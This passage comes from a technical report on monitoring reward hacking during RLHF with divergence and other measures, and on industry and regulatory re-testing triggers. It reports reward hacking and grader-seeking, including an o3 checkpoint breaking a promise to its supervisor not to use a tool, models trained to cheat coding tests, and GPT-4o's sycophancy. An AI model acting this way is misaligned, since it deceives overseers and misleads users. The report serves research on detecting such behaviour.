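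Bajaj's conclusion is therefore too strong for a run with a calibrated divergence budget. But the warning comes from the pilot's quality scores, and it becomes unreliable when the new run differs from the pilot or the exploit is too rare to affect the mean.

### Independent quality and the proxy–gold gap

The developer can track quality directly by sampling responses from each checkpoint on a fixed set of prompts and having an independent judge compare them with the reference model's responses. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reports such comparisons throughout training for four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. GPT-4 judged each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and a tie counted as half a win. With an ordinary reward model and no KL penalty, win rates fell markedly late in training. A KL penalty made training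 more stable but limited the improvement.

With 500 prompts, this method takes 1,000 judgements per checkpoint. Using far fewer prompts is risky. Verma reports that a ranking based on 36 samples changed when the test grew to 500.

The developer can also compare the judge's scores with the proxy reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines the "proxy gap" as true reward minus proxy reward. The judge's scores and the proxy reward often have different units, so their difference means little, but both can be converted to win rates. For each prompt, the Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference between the proxy scores of the policy's response and the reference's response into a predicted probability that the policy's response wins. The average of these probabilities is the reward model's predicted win rate, which the developer can compare with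 the win rate from the judge. The figures below are invented.

| Checkpoint | Predicted win rate | Judge's win rate | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 60% | 57% | 3 |
| Middle | 75% | 64% | 11 |
| Late | 88% | 59% | 29 |

The gap widens between the early and middle checkpoints even though quality is still improving. Some widening is normal in a healthy run, and a KL penalty can add to it. The gap therefore indicates how much of the reward gain is real, and the judge's win rate shows whether quality has started to fall.

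### Disagreement between reward models

A developer can train several reward models on the same preferences, with different random seeds or different samples of the data, and measure how much their scores differ on the policy's responses. The reward models should agree fairly well on text similar to their training data and may disagree on other text. Disagreement can therefore show that the policy is producing responses the reward models cannot score reliably, even if its mean divergence from the reference model is small.

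Raw scores are not comparable between reward models, since only differences between scores from the same model have meaning. Before comparing them, the developer should subtract from each score that model's average score for the reference's responses to the same prompt. Suppose three reward models rate a response 3.0, 2.8 and 0.2 points above the reference's average. The mean gain is 2.0, but one model rates the response almost no better than the reference's average, so someone should read it.

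Most of the extra compute goes into training the additional reward models, since scoring a few thousand monitoring responses takes little. The main weakness of measuring disagreement is that it misses errors the models share. If every model has learned to favour length, they may all score a padded answer about 3 points above the reference model's average, and their disagreement will be close to zero.

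Most of the evidence concerns ensembles used as the training reward. In the 2025 InfoRM paper, Miao and colleagues tested three versions of an ensemble, which used the average score, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. On helpfulness prompts, policies trained with InfoRM beat those trained on a single ordinary reward model by 20 to 67 percentage points, measured as wins minus losses, and those trained on the averaged ensemble by 13 to 34 points. The smaller margin suggests, indirectly, that the averaged ensemble improved on the single model.

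Li and colleagues cite work by Eisenstein and colleagues showing that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it, because their members share systematic errors. Low disagreement among members is therefore weak evidence of safety. It is even weaker if training penalises disagreement, because the policy learns to avoid responses that divide the ensemble, including some that would have exposed a problem.

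### The highest divergences

The mean can hide a large change on a few prompts, so the developer should also record high quantiles of divergence across prompts, such as the 99th percentile. A fixed quantile is better than the maximum, which tends to grow with the number of prompts. Recording quantiles requires no new samples, but high estimates need checking because they may be due to chance. If the log ratios of responses to the same prompt have a standard deviation of 4 nats, and each prompt gets one response, the estimate will be more than 9 nats too high for about 1% of prompts. Averaging over 16 new responses to each prompt with a high estimate reduces the standard error to 1 nat.

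Quantiles over tokens need more care. In the earlier example, a once-in-a-million behaviour spreads to 1% of responses. If a single unusual token begins the behaviour, that token has a log ratio of 9.2 nats. But if responses are 200 tokens long, it makes up only one token in 20,000, so even the 99.9th percentile over all tokens would miss it.

A better method is to record the largest token log ratio in each response and take a high quantile of those values. About ten of 1,000 responses would contain the unusual token, so the 99.5th percentile would probably reveal it. This method needs the log ratio of the token the policy chose, because the Rao-Blackwellised estimator, though better for the mean, gives only about 0.08 nats at the position where the behaviour begins, whichever token the policy chooses.

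Comparing the high quantile with the median helps distinguish rare behaviour from a general change of style. A new greeting in every response raises both, while a behaviour in 1% of responses raises only the high quantile.

The case for these quantiles rests more on arithmetic than on experiments. *The post-training instrument cluster*, a practitioner's guide by von Csefalvay (2025), makes the related recommendation of inspecting the batch behind any sudden spike in KL. Its sample code also prints a warning when the KL reported by the training software exceeds 0.5, whether that figure is per token or per response. This default is unsafe unless the user knows which of the two the software reports.

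### Response length and entropy

Response length is easy to measure and can reveal when a model is padding its answers to exploit a reward model that favours length, a common problem that divergence per token may miss. The developer should record the mean, the spread and the share of responses that reach the length limit. Von Csefalvay recommends investigating if the mean changes by more than 30% from the supervised model's, if the variance changes by more than 50%, or if more than 20% of responses reach the limit. These thresholds are rules of thumb, and responses may also get longer because they have improved.

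The guide also says that changes in length often come hundreds of steps before more obvious failures. But in Verma's run, accuracy had fallen by step 1000 and the table first lists excessive length at step 1302, so stable length is no substitute for a quality score.

Entropy measures how varied a policy's responses are. It is the average of −ln π(y | x) over responses sampled from the policy, and it is closely related to divergence:

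KL(π ‖ ρ) = surprise − entropy

where surprise is the average of −ln ρ(y | x) over the same responses, or how unlikely the reference finds them. Both parts come from log-probabilities that the developer already has. The table shows why it is worth separating them, using the earlier example of a reference with 1,000 equally likely phrasings.

| Policy | Surprise (nats) | Entropy (nats) | Divergence (nats) |
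|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the reference | 6.9 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Always uses one of the reference's phrasings | 6.9 | 0 | 6.9 |
| Uses 1,000 new phrasings, each 1,000 times less likely under the reference | 13.8 | 6.9 | 6.9 |

The last two policies have the same divergence for different reasons. One has stopped varying its replies, while the other is as varied as before but produces text that is unlikely under the reference.

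Judges who see one response at a time can miss a loss of variety. Bajaj cites a study of AI agents by Pandey in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluation periods while output diversity fell by a factor of 6.5. Entropy measures variation in the responses to each prompt, so the developer should separately check whether responses to different prompts have become alike.

### Outliers inside a reward model

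Some measurements use a network's internal activity. InfoRM converts each response into a list of numbers, called a latent representation, and calculates the reward from it. The reward model is trained so that the representation predicts people's preferences, with a penalty for retaining other information about the response. In principle, a harmless new greeting should therefore have little effect on the representation.

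In the original InfoRM paper, Miao and colleagues use these representations to calculate a Cluster Separation Index. They group the tuned policy's responses into clusters, then measure the distance from each cluster's centre to the nearest response from the supervised model. The index adds up these distances, weighting each by the number of responses in its cluster:

CSI = Σ (responses in cluster) × (distance to nearest supervised response)

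For example, if 90 responses form a cluster 0.5 units away and the other 10 form a cluster 8 units away, the index is 45 + 80 = 125. The small, distant cluster contributes most of the total. The index also grows with the number of responses, so checkpoints should be compared using samples of the same size.

In a run on helpfulness prompts with an ordinary reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. Outliers appeared at the same time, and most of them showed signs of overoptimisation, according to an evaluation with GPT-4. With InfoRM as the training reward, the index stayed much lower.

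The 2025 follow-up replaces the index with a simpler figure, the share of responses that are outliers. It scales each response's distance from the average supervised response by how much supervised responses normally vary in that direction, so a distance of 2 units is unusual where the normal spread is 0.5 units but ordinary where it is 2. If supervised representations follow a normal distribution, the outlier cut-off can be set so that only 1% of supervised responses would exceed it.

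In runs with an ordinary reward model, across four language models, this share stayed low early in training and rose sharply later. In a test on one model, only the new distance clearly separated the responses that GPT-4 had labelled as exploits; the ordinary straight-line distance used by the original index did not. This is a reason to prefer the newer measure, though the two methods use distance differently.

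The 1% false-alarm rate is only nominal, because the researchers removed unusual supervised responses before estimating the normal spread. Removing them makes the estimated spread smaller, which could cause more false alarms. A developer should measure the false-alarm rate on supervised responses that were not used in the estimate.

Both measures require an InfoRM model, because outliers inside an ordinary reward model did not reliably correspond to exploits. A developer can train an InfoRM model only for monitoring and use a different reward model for fine-tuning. The original paper acknowledges some delay in detection.

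### Energy loss inside the policy

*The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measures "energy loss" in the policy's final layer. A layer of a language model receives a list of numbers for each token and outputs another list. Energy loss is the sum of the absolute values of the inputs minus the sum of the absolute values of the outputs. If the final layer receives (3, −4, 1) and outputs (2, −1, 2), its energy loss is 8 − 5 = 3. The paper averages this over a response's tokens. The measurement requires access to the policy's internal activity but no additional model.

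Energy loss in the final layer rose during training in all the models tested, and it rose more in responses that GPT-4 labelled as exploits. It also rises in normal responses, so an increase alone is not a sign of trouble. Under certain conditions, higher energy loss provably lowers an upper limit on how closely a response relates to its prompt, but relevance does not necessarily fall when that limit does.

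They also penalised changes in energy loss during training. On helpfulness prompts, the resulting Llama 3 8B policy won 59% and lost 11% of comparisons with a policy trained using a KL penalty. This supports using energy loss as a training penalty, which is different from using it for detection.

The evidence for energy loss and for the InfoRM measures is not fully independent, because the papers share several authors and use GPT-4 to label exploits according to the same kinds of fault, such as excessive caution, irrelevance and repetition. The results give little reason to expect either measure to catch a fluent, relevant answer that is subtly false. The papers also present their main results as graphs, but a developer setting an alarm would need to know how many exploits it misses and how many good responses it flags.

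### Testing for grader-seeking

A model may behave well only because it expects its grader to reward good behaviour. As long as the grader rewards what developers want, this model's responses can be identical to those of a model that shares the developers' aims. When the responses are identical, developers cannot use divergence or a quality score to tell the two models apart.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, measure reward-seeking by changing what a model believes about its grader. They fine-tune two copies of the model on different sets of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One set might state that the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another, while the other set reverses the preferences. If both copies follow the grader, their behaviour will differ in a predictable way.

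The documents have to give the grader and the users opposite preferences. Otherwise, a model that cares only about users might assume that users want whatever the grader wants. The researchers instil the beliefs through training because a model that reads them in a prompt may recognise that it is being tested.

They applied the method to checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a training run focused on capabilities, without safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it needed that tool to finish its work. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

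| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 |

In each condition, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. The late checkpoint's honesty therefore depended heavily on what it believed the grader would reward. Across 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader also rose on average during training, though the increase was clear on only some tasks. Preferences between the other parties changed little.

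The method also distinguished models trained to cheat on coding tests from the same models before that training. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

The full set of coding-style tests took 36 fine-tuned models per checkpoint, each trained on about 20 million tokens, for a total of about 720 million. A single comparison needs only two models, but the researchers had to revise their documents and training method extensively before it worked reliably. On a new model, a result of zero could mean either that the model does not seek its grader's approval or that the documents failed to change its beliefs.

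The evidence of growth during training comes from one run, mostly on short coding tasks. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a sudden rise could give early warning that a grader is rewarding unintended behaviour, but they have not validated this use. For now, the test is better suited to a few important checkpoints than to continuous monitoring.

### Reading the measurements together

In every case in the table below, proxy reward is rising. "Low" and "high" divergence mean below and above the budget from a comparable pilot, and an independent judge rates quality.

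| Divergence | Quality | Likeliest explanation | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Rising | Real improvement | Read responses from the prompts with the highest divergence, in case the average hides a rare failure |
| Low | Falling | An exploit that the reference already produces occasionally, or a reward that favours the wrong answers | Read the responses with the highest proxy reward, and confirm that nobody has reset the reference |
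| High | Rising | The pilot underestimated the safe range, or much of the divergence is a harmless change of style | Have people rate a sample, in case the judge shares the reward model's biases |
| High | Falling | Overoptimisation | Compare with the best earlier checkpoint, using ensemble disagreement, length and entropy to find what changed |

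## What makes developers re-test a changed model

Developers update their models far more often than they do full safety assessments, so companies and legislators have had to decide which changes require a new assessment. Most of their rules depend on whether the model has become more capable. Others depend on how much computation the change took, how much time has passed, or how widely the developer is about to release the model. No published company framework or law appears to use divergence from a reference model.

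### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. The first version, in 2023, required new tests whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, and every three months to catch the effects of fine-tuning. Effective compute is training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms. A model trained with twice the computation and methods twice as efficient has four times the effective compute.

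Anthropic found the three-month interval too short because it forced teams to put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing and better methods. A version history from Anthropic (2026) records that one round of tests finished three days late, which gave staff time to improve how they drew out the model's abilities. In October 2024 the company extended the interval to six months of accumulated post-training improvements. It measured these in calendar time because it had no better metric for their effect, so six months of light tuning counted the same as six months of intensive reinforcement learning.

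Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and neither number remains as a trigger. Under version 3.4, in force since July 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones. Between reports, it must publish an analysis of a single model in two situations:

- It publicly deploys a model that it judges significantly more capable than every model whose main risks it has already analysed in public.
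- It judges that an internal model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those of every model already analysed. It then has 30 days to publish.

The policy doesn't define "significantly" numerically. The 30 days start only once the company has made its judgement, and the company has no deadline for making it. Questions of interpretation go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. That officer and the chief executive approve each Risk Report and decide whether deployment or development can go ahead. If their case relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body in Anthropic's governance, must also approve the report.

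The test for public models depends only on capability. An update that made a model more willing to deceive people, without making it more capable, would not require an off-cycle analysis. The next regular Risk Report would still have to include alignment evaluations of the model.

Anthropic has also used a particular model, Claude Opus 4.5, as a kind of reference model, though it compared models' capabilities rather than the probabilities they gave to responses. When it launched Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities. Anthropic explained that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it wanted. It published such a report for Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

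### OpenAI

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, a beta version from December 2023, called for new evaluations after any major algorithmic breakthrough or whenever effective compute had more than doubled. The current *Preparedness Framework* (2025) instead covers any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold whose risks OpenAI has not already addressed in a report on its safeguards. The thresholds concern biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research.

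Every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release externally is covered. Significant changes in how it deploys an existing model, such as releasing the weights or letting customers fine-tune it, are also covered if they make the earlier reports no longer applicable. Incremental updates and distilled models (usually smaller models trained to imitate a larger one) are covered only if they bring unexpectedly significant increases in capability.

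A footnote adds that if a model has been found to be below the "High" threshold, fine-tuned versions of it will ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe their capabilities have increased significantly. This exemption would normally cover a routine round of preference tuning. The footnote does not specify what would count as a reason, and without new tests OpenAI might have little evidence of an increase.

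The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, decides whether unclear cases are covered. A covered model goes through automated evaluations with pass marks fixed in advance. The group reviews the results and can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for deeper investigation, such as testing by human experts. A model at the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one at the Critical threshold also needs them during development. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

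In 2026 a model reached the Critical threshold for the first time. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the threshold for cybersecurity. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the company paused two weeks of reinforcement learning meant to prepare models for deployment and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. After more tests, OpenAI confirmed in September, in *Path to Astra*, that the model met the threshold. Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

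OpenAI also announced in August that it was rewriting the framework, although the September assessment still used the existing thresholds. Since then, OpenAI has described a second kind of trigger, based on access. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. A model can therefore need a new review even if its weights have not changed, because more people will be able to use it and it may have access to more systems.

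### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has also moved away from fixed multiples. In the first version, from May 2024, the company aimed to evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Under the September 2025 version, it assesses a new frontier model before its first external deployment, and later versions of that model if they have meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance.

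The framework gives no figure for either condition. Early-warning tests are meant to show when a model is approaching a critical capability level, the point at which it could cause severe harm without further safeguards. Internal safety councils then review whether the mitigations are adequate.

All three companies first used a multiple of effective compute as the trigger for re-testing, and later replaced it with a judgement about capability. The newer rules are closer to the companies' concerns, because the same amount of compute can produce very different abilities. But an outsider could in principle have checked whether effective compute had grown fourfold, and would find it much harder to dispute a company's view that an increase in capability was not "significant".

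### The European Union's compute test

The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, still use computation to measure modification. A company that modifies someone else's model can become the provider of a new one, with the legal duties that follow. The indicative threshold is for the modification to use one-third as much computation as the original model's training.

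If the original model took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, a company that fine-tuned it with more than 10²⁵ further operations would count as a provider. If the company cannot find out how much computation the original took, and the original is a model with "systemic risk", the threshold is one-third of the 10²⁵ operations at which the EU's AI Act presumes such risk. The company does this calculation itself, and the Commission's AI Office supervises compliance. A company that crosses the threshold with a systemic-risk model must notify the Commission and assess and mitigate the model's risks. For other models, its duties cover only the modification.

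Preference tuning can transform a model without coming near this threshold. The InstructGPT paper reports that training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computation, compared with 4.9 for supervised fine-tuning of the largest model and 60 for reinforcement learning. The two tuning stages took less than 2% of the original computation, yet they turned a model that continued text into one that followed instructions. Developers now use far more computation for reinforcement learning, which brings some runs closer to the one-third threshold. Even so, the amount of computation does not show what a model learned. When Ziegler and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of their reward, the model learned to produce explicit text, but the run took as much computation as a correct run of the same length would have.

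The one-third test does not apply to a provider's further work on its own model. The guidelines treat everything the provider does after the main pretraining run as part of the same model's lifecycle, so the provider needs another rule for deciding when to reassess the model.

### Reassessment under the EU Code of Practice

That rule comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025 that providers can use to show compliance with the AI Act. Providers who sign it must update their report on a systemic-risk model if they have reasonable grounds to believe that their justification for accepting its risks no longer holds. One of the Code's examples is further post-training that materially changes what the model can do or tends to do. If the provider makes the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed model.

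Under its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, OpenAI updates its report on a model covered by the EU's AI Act after a new risk assessment if the basis for accepting the model's risks has been materially undermined. The framework's example for post-training mentions capabilities but not propensities. OpenAI may also run lighter evaluations to find out whether it needs a fuller response, either when it releases an updated model or when it has reason to believe a model's risks have changed.

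For its most capable models, OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the report. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is "similarly safe or safer".

The last exemption, which comes from the Code, requires comparing the new model with a "safe reference model", an earlier model whose risks the provider has already found acceptable. The new model must have no materially different risk scenarios and must score at most negligibly higher than the reference on relevant lightweight benchmarks. The provider must also know of no difference in design, behaviour or safeguards that could be expected to increase the risk.

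This is closer to a divergence trigger than any of the company rules, because the provider has to compare a changed model with a fixed earlier one. But the numerical part of the comparison uses benchmark scores, and two models with the same scores can respond very differently to everything outside the benchmarks. The last condition covers differences in behaviour, but only those the provider knows about.

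### California, New York and federal proposals

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers frontier models, which it defines as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. A developer could therefore bring a model within the law by tuning it for long enough.

For models already covered, the trigger is a matter of judgement. National Law Review explains that a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every report must include basic facts such as the release date and intended uses, and companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk.

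SB 53 does not define "substantially modified", but it requires each large developer to publish a framework explaining how it decides that a modification is substantial enough to need a new report. The framework must also cover assessing risks before the company deploys a model or uses it extensively internally (Mayer Brown, 2025). The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. A developer could adopt a divergence threshold as its definition without any change in the law, but it would have to justify the choice.

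New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that amendments would bring it close to California's law. The legislature's original text treated some distilled models as frontier models if the distillation cost more than $5 million in computation. Under OpenAI's framework, by contrast, a model distilled from one below the High threshold ordinarily needs no further safety measures.

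Anthropic has proposed a federal law that would require developers to publish a system card, a summary of a model's tests and safeguards, when they deploy a model, and to update the card if they substantially modify the model. The outline of the proposal gives no measure of a substantial modification either.

### Changes approved in advance for medical software

Medical regulators have faced the same problem with software that manufacturers retrain after approval. In the United States, manufacturers generally need new clearance for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Applying this rule to every retrained model would require repeated submissions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), so in 2022 Congress allowed the agency to approve some changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan.

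Under the FDA's guidance on AI-enabled software, finalised in December 2024, a predetermined change control plan has three parts. The manufacturer first describes the changes it intends to make. It then gives a protocol for each change, covering the data, the retraining method, the tests and the results the new version must achieve. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the protocol controls the risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can release a changed version without a new submission if the change is in the plan and passes its tests.

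An FDA discussion paper from 2019 illustrates the idea with software that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer's plan is to reduce false alarms while keeping the software at least as sensitive as before. If a retrained version does this, the manufacturer can release it without further review. If the software can also predict instability 15 minutes before it begins, the manufacturer needs a new review before advertising this, because the plan did not include that use.

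The FDA's approach differs from the AI frameworks mainly in timing. The manufacturer commits to a test and a pass mark before making the change, and an outside body agrees to them. An AI developer working under SB 53 or its own framework can decide whether a modification is substantial after seeing the result. The FDA's approach would be harder to apply to a general-purpose chatbot, because nobody can list all the chatbot's uses in advance. The FDA's approach also measures performance on a stated task, so it provides no precedent for a trigger based on divergence.

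### The search for a divergence trigger

The table compares the rules that apply when a developer or manufacturer changes an existing model.

| Rule | Quantity | Threshold | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, public models | Capability compared with models already analysed | "Significantly" higher | Anthropic |
| OpenAI, incremental updates | Capability | Unexpectedly significant increase | Safety Advisory Group in unclear cases |
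| Google DeepMind | Capability or performance | Meaningful or material increase | Google DeepMind |
| EU guidelines, for modifiers | Training computation | One-third of the original | The modifier, supervised by the AI Office |
| EU Code of Practice | The case for accepting the risks | Materially undermined | The provider, supervised by the AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | Extent of modification | "Substantially modified", not defined | The developer, under its published framework |
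| FDA change plans | Type of change and test results | Set in each plan | The manufacturer, under a plan the FDA has authorised |

None of these rules refers to KL divergence or any other measure of how differently two versions of a model respond to the same prompts. A search of company policies, laws and regulatory guidance found no other rule that does. Companies may still use such a measure in unpublished release procedures.

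The most similar published proposal is about pretraining. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that AI companies agree on log-perplexity limits and pass each one only after meeting a specified safety milestone. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln π over the tokens of a fixed text, so it is higher when the model assigns the text a lower probability. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that OpenAI used a snapshot of its own code kept out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, where lower is better. At about 0.76, models began consistently solving mathematics problems that had long been open.

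This quantity is closely related to divergence. If p is the distribution that the text comes from, then

log-perplexity = entropy of p + KL(p ‖ π)

The entropy is the same for every model, so when a model's log-perplexity falls, its divergence from the source of the text falls by the same amount. If OpenAI's figures are in nats, GPT-4 was 0.08 nats per token closer to that source than GPT-3.5. Pachocki's limit would therefore apply to how closely a model matches human-made data, not to how far tuning has moved it.

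Preference tuning would not count towards such a limit, because OpenAI measures log-perplexity on the base model, before tuning begins. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores although they are almost three years apart, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and reasoning. Scores are also hard to compare between companies, because they depend on the training data and on how each model divides text into tokens.

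### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A small update can cause serious problems without making a model more capable. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI explained what had gone wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025).

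The update combined several changes intended to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone. One added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers from ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people used. This proxy reward diverged from quality because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so it could favour agreement even where it was unhelpful. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

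OpenAI ran its usual checks on the update before release. Offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, including those of behaviour. A/B tests, which compared the reactions of small groups using the new version with those of people using the old one, also generally looked good. None of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

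The only warning came from some of the experienced staff whom OpenAI asks to talk to each new model before launch. They reported that this model's behaviour felt slightly off. They did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The test results were positive, though, and OpenAI launched the update because the people who had tried it in the A/B tests seemed to like it. It later called this the wrong decision.

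The release began on Thursday 24 April and was complete the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had realised that the model was not behaving as intended. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The capability rules in OpenAI's framework offered little protection here, because flattery does not make a model more able to build weapons or automate research. Comparing the two versions' responses might have drawn attention to the change. OpenAI published no divergence figure for the update, so outsiders cannot tell whether it changed GPT-4o's responses more than earlier updates that caused no trouble.

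OpenAI afterwards committed to treating behavioural issues, such as deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also planned to add sycophancy evaluations, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some volunteers try new versions before release. The company had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and it promised to announce even subtle updates in future.

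## Designing and testing a divergence trigger for release

A developer can reasonably use a divergence threshold to send a model for review, but should not skip the review just because divergence is below the threshold. A large change in a model's responses needs an explanation whatever caused it, and a small average change can still hide a serious fault. No published study appears to have tested such a trigger on real release decisions, so the evidence comes from smaller experiments and from arithmetic.

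### The case for a trigger and the case against

Measuring divergence takes very little computation compared with training, since 5,000 responses of 200 tokens each come to a million tokens. Nobody has to label or rate the responses, and the developer gets the result before any user can report harm. The measure also detects changes to the model that take little computation to make.

Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, came closest to a test. They trained 256 variants of six language models, mostly for narrow purposes such as answering medical questions. They counted how often each variant chose a different answer from the original model on multiple-choice questions outside that purpose. The share of changed answers had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the divergence on those questions.

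One of the medical updates used only 2,000 training questions, but it changed 9.9% of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers on other subjects. 7.7% of all answers on those subjects switched between right and wrong. Accuracy rose by 1.1 percentage points because slightly more answers became right than became wrong. Neither a rule based on computation nor an accuracy test would have flagged this update.

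A divergence trigger only has to show people where to look, so it can be useful even though divergence does not distinguish good changes from bad ones. A new greeting can add several nats, and a useful update ought to change the model. To separate expected changes from unexpected ones, Usama and Qadir propose that the developer declare, before training, which inputs an update should affect. Only changes elsewhere then count against it. They note that the EU's AI Act has a similar exemption for changes that the provider determined in advance in its initial conformity assessment. Their approach works less well for a broad round of preference tuning, which may affect almost every response.

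The objection that an average misses rare failures is harder to answer. Even the correlation of 0.94 depends on comparing very different updates. Among variants that changed fewer than 6% of answers, it fell to 0.74, and variants with a mean divergence between 0.01 and 0.03 nats changed anywhere from 1.4% to 5.2% of answers. These figures also count all changed answers, few of which may be harmful. Measuring sensitive topics separately helps, but it would still miss a fault on a topic that nobody included.

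Divergence is a useful addition to behavioural evaluations but a poor replacement for them. Critics might prefer to spend the effort on more evaluations, which measure harm directly. However, evaluations cover only the kinds of harm that somebody thought to test for, which did not include sycophancy before the GPT-4o update. Divergence can reveal changes that nobody thought to test for, provided the prompts bring them out.

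### A complete rule

The table gives one possible rule. Its numbers are illustrative.

| Element | Setting |
|---|---|
| Reference | The last version to pass a full safety assessment; only another full assessment can replace it |
| Candidate | The exact version intended for release, including its system prompt |
| Prompts | 1,000 from ordinary use and ten safety-relevant groups of 400, all kept out of training |
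| Measure | KL(candidate ‖ reference) in nats per response |
| Estimator | Rao-Blackwellised, in 32-bit precision, with k1 as a check |
| Samples | One response per prompt at temperature 1 |
| Uncertainty | The upper end of the 95% confidence interval must be below the threshold |
| Also logged | Forward KL, divergence per token, response length, and divergence from the current release and from the original supervised model |
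| Thresholds | One for ordinary prompts and one for each safety group, calibrated together on past checkpoints |
| Reviewers | A named evaluation lead and a named official who can halt release, both outside the training team |

Comparing each update only with the one before would hide gradual change, just as resets do during training. Usama and Qadir applied four updates in turn to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. After the fourth, it gave a different answer from the original model on 41.1% of the questions outside the declared purposes of all four updates.

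A fixed reference would cause a different problem, because harmless changes would build up until every update crossed the threshold. Measuring from the last fully assessed version avoids both problems. It also keeps the rule from delaying an emergency withdrawal, since going back to the assessed version reduces the divergence to zero.

Including the system prompt in the comparison catches changes that comparing the weights alone would miss. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* defines the reference as the model under a fixed baseline prompt, so a revised prompt counts as a change in behaviour. The developer should also measure divergence in each setting where people will use the model. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) points out that a divergence limit measured under one prompt context is not guaranteed to hold in plain chat.

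The safety-relevant groups might cover weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm, deception, flattery and rash personal decisions. Each group needs its own threshold, because a rise of 5 nats in the mean divergence of one group of 400 prompts would raise the mean over all 5,000 prompts by only 0.4 nats.

More thresholds also mean more false alarms. If each of the 11 thresholds flagged 10% of good updates, and the flags were independent, 69% of good updates would cross at least one. The developer should therefore set the thresholds together, so that only 10% of good past updates cross any of them.

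If the spread is 3 nats between prompts and 4 between responses, as assumed earlier, the standard error is about 0.16 nats for the ordinary prompts and 0.25 for each safety group. Using the upper end of the interval makes the developer responsible for measuring precisely. For example, a reading of 9.8 nats with a standard error of 0.2 has an upper limit of 10.2, so it would trigger review at a threshold of 10. A team cannot avoid review by taking fewer samples, because that usually widens the interval.

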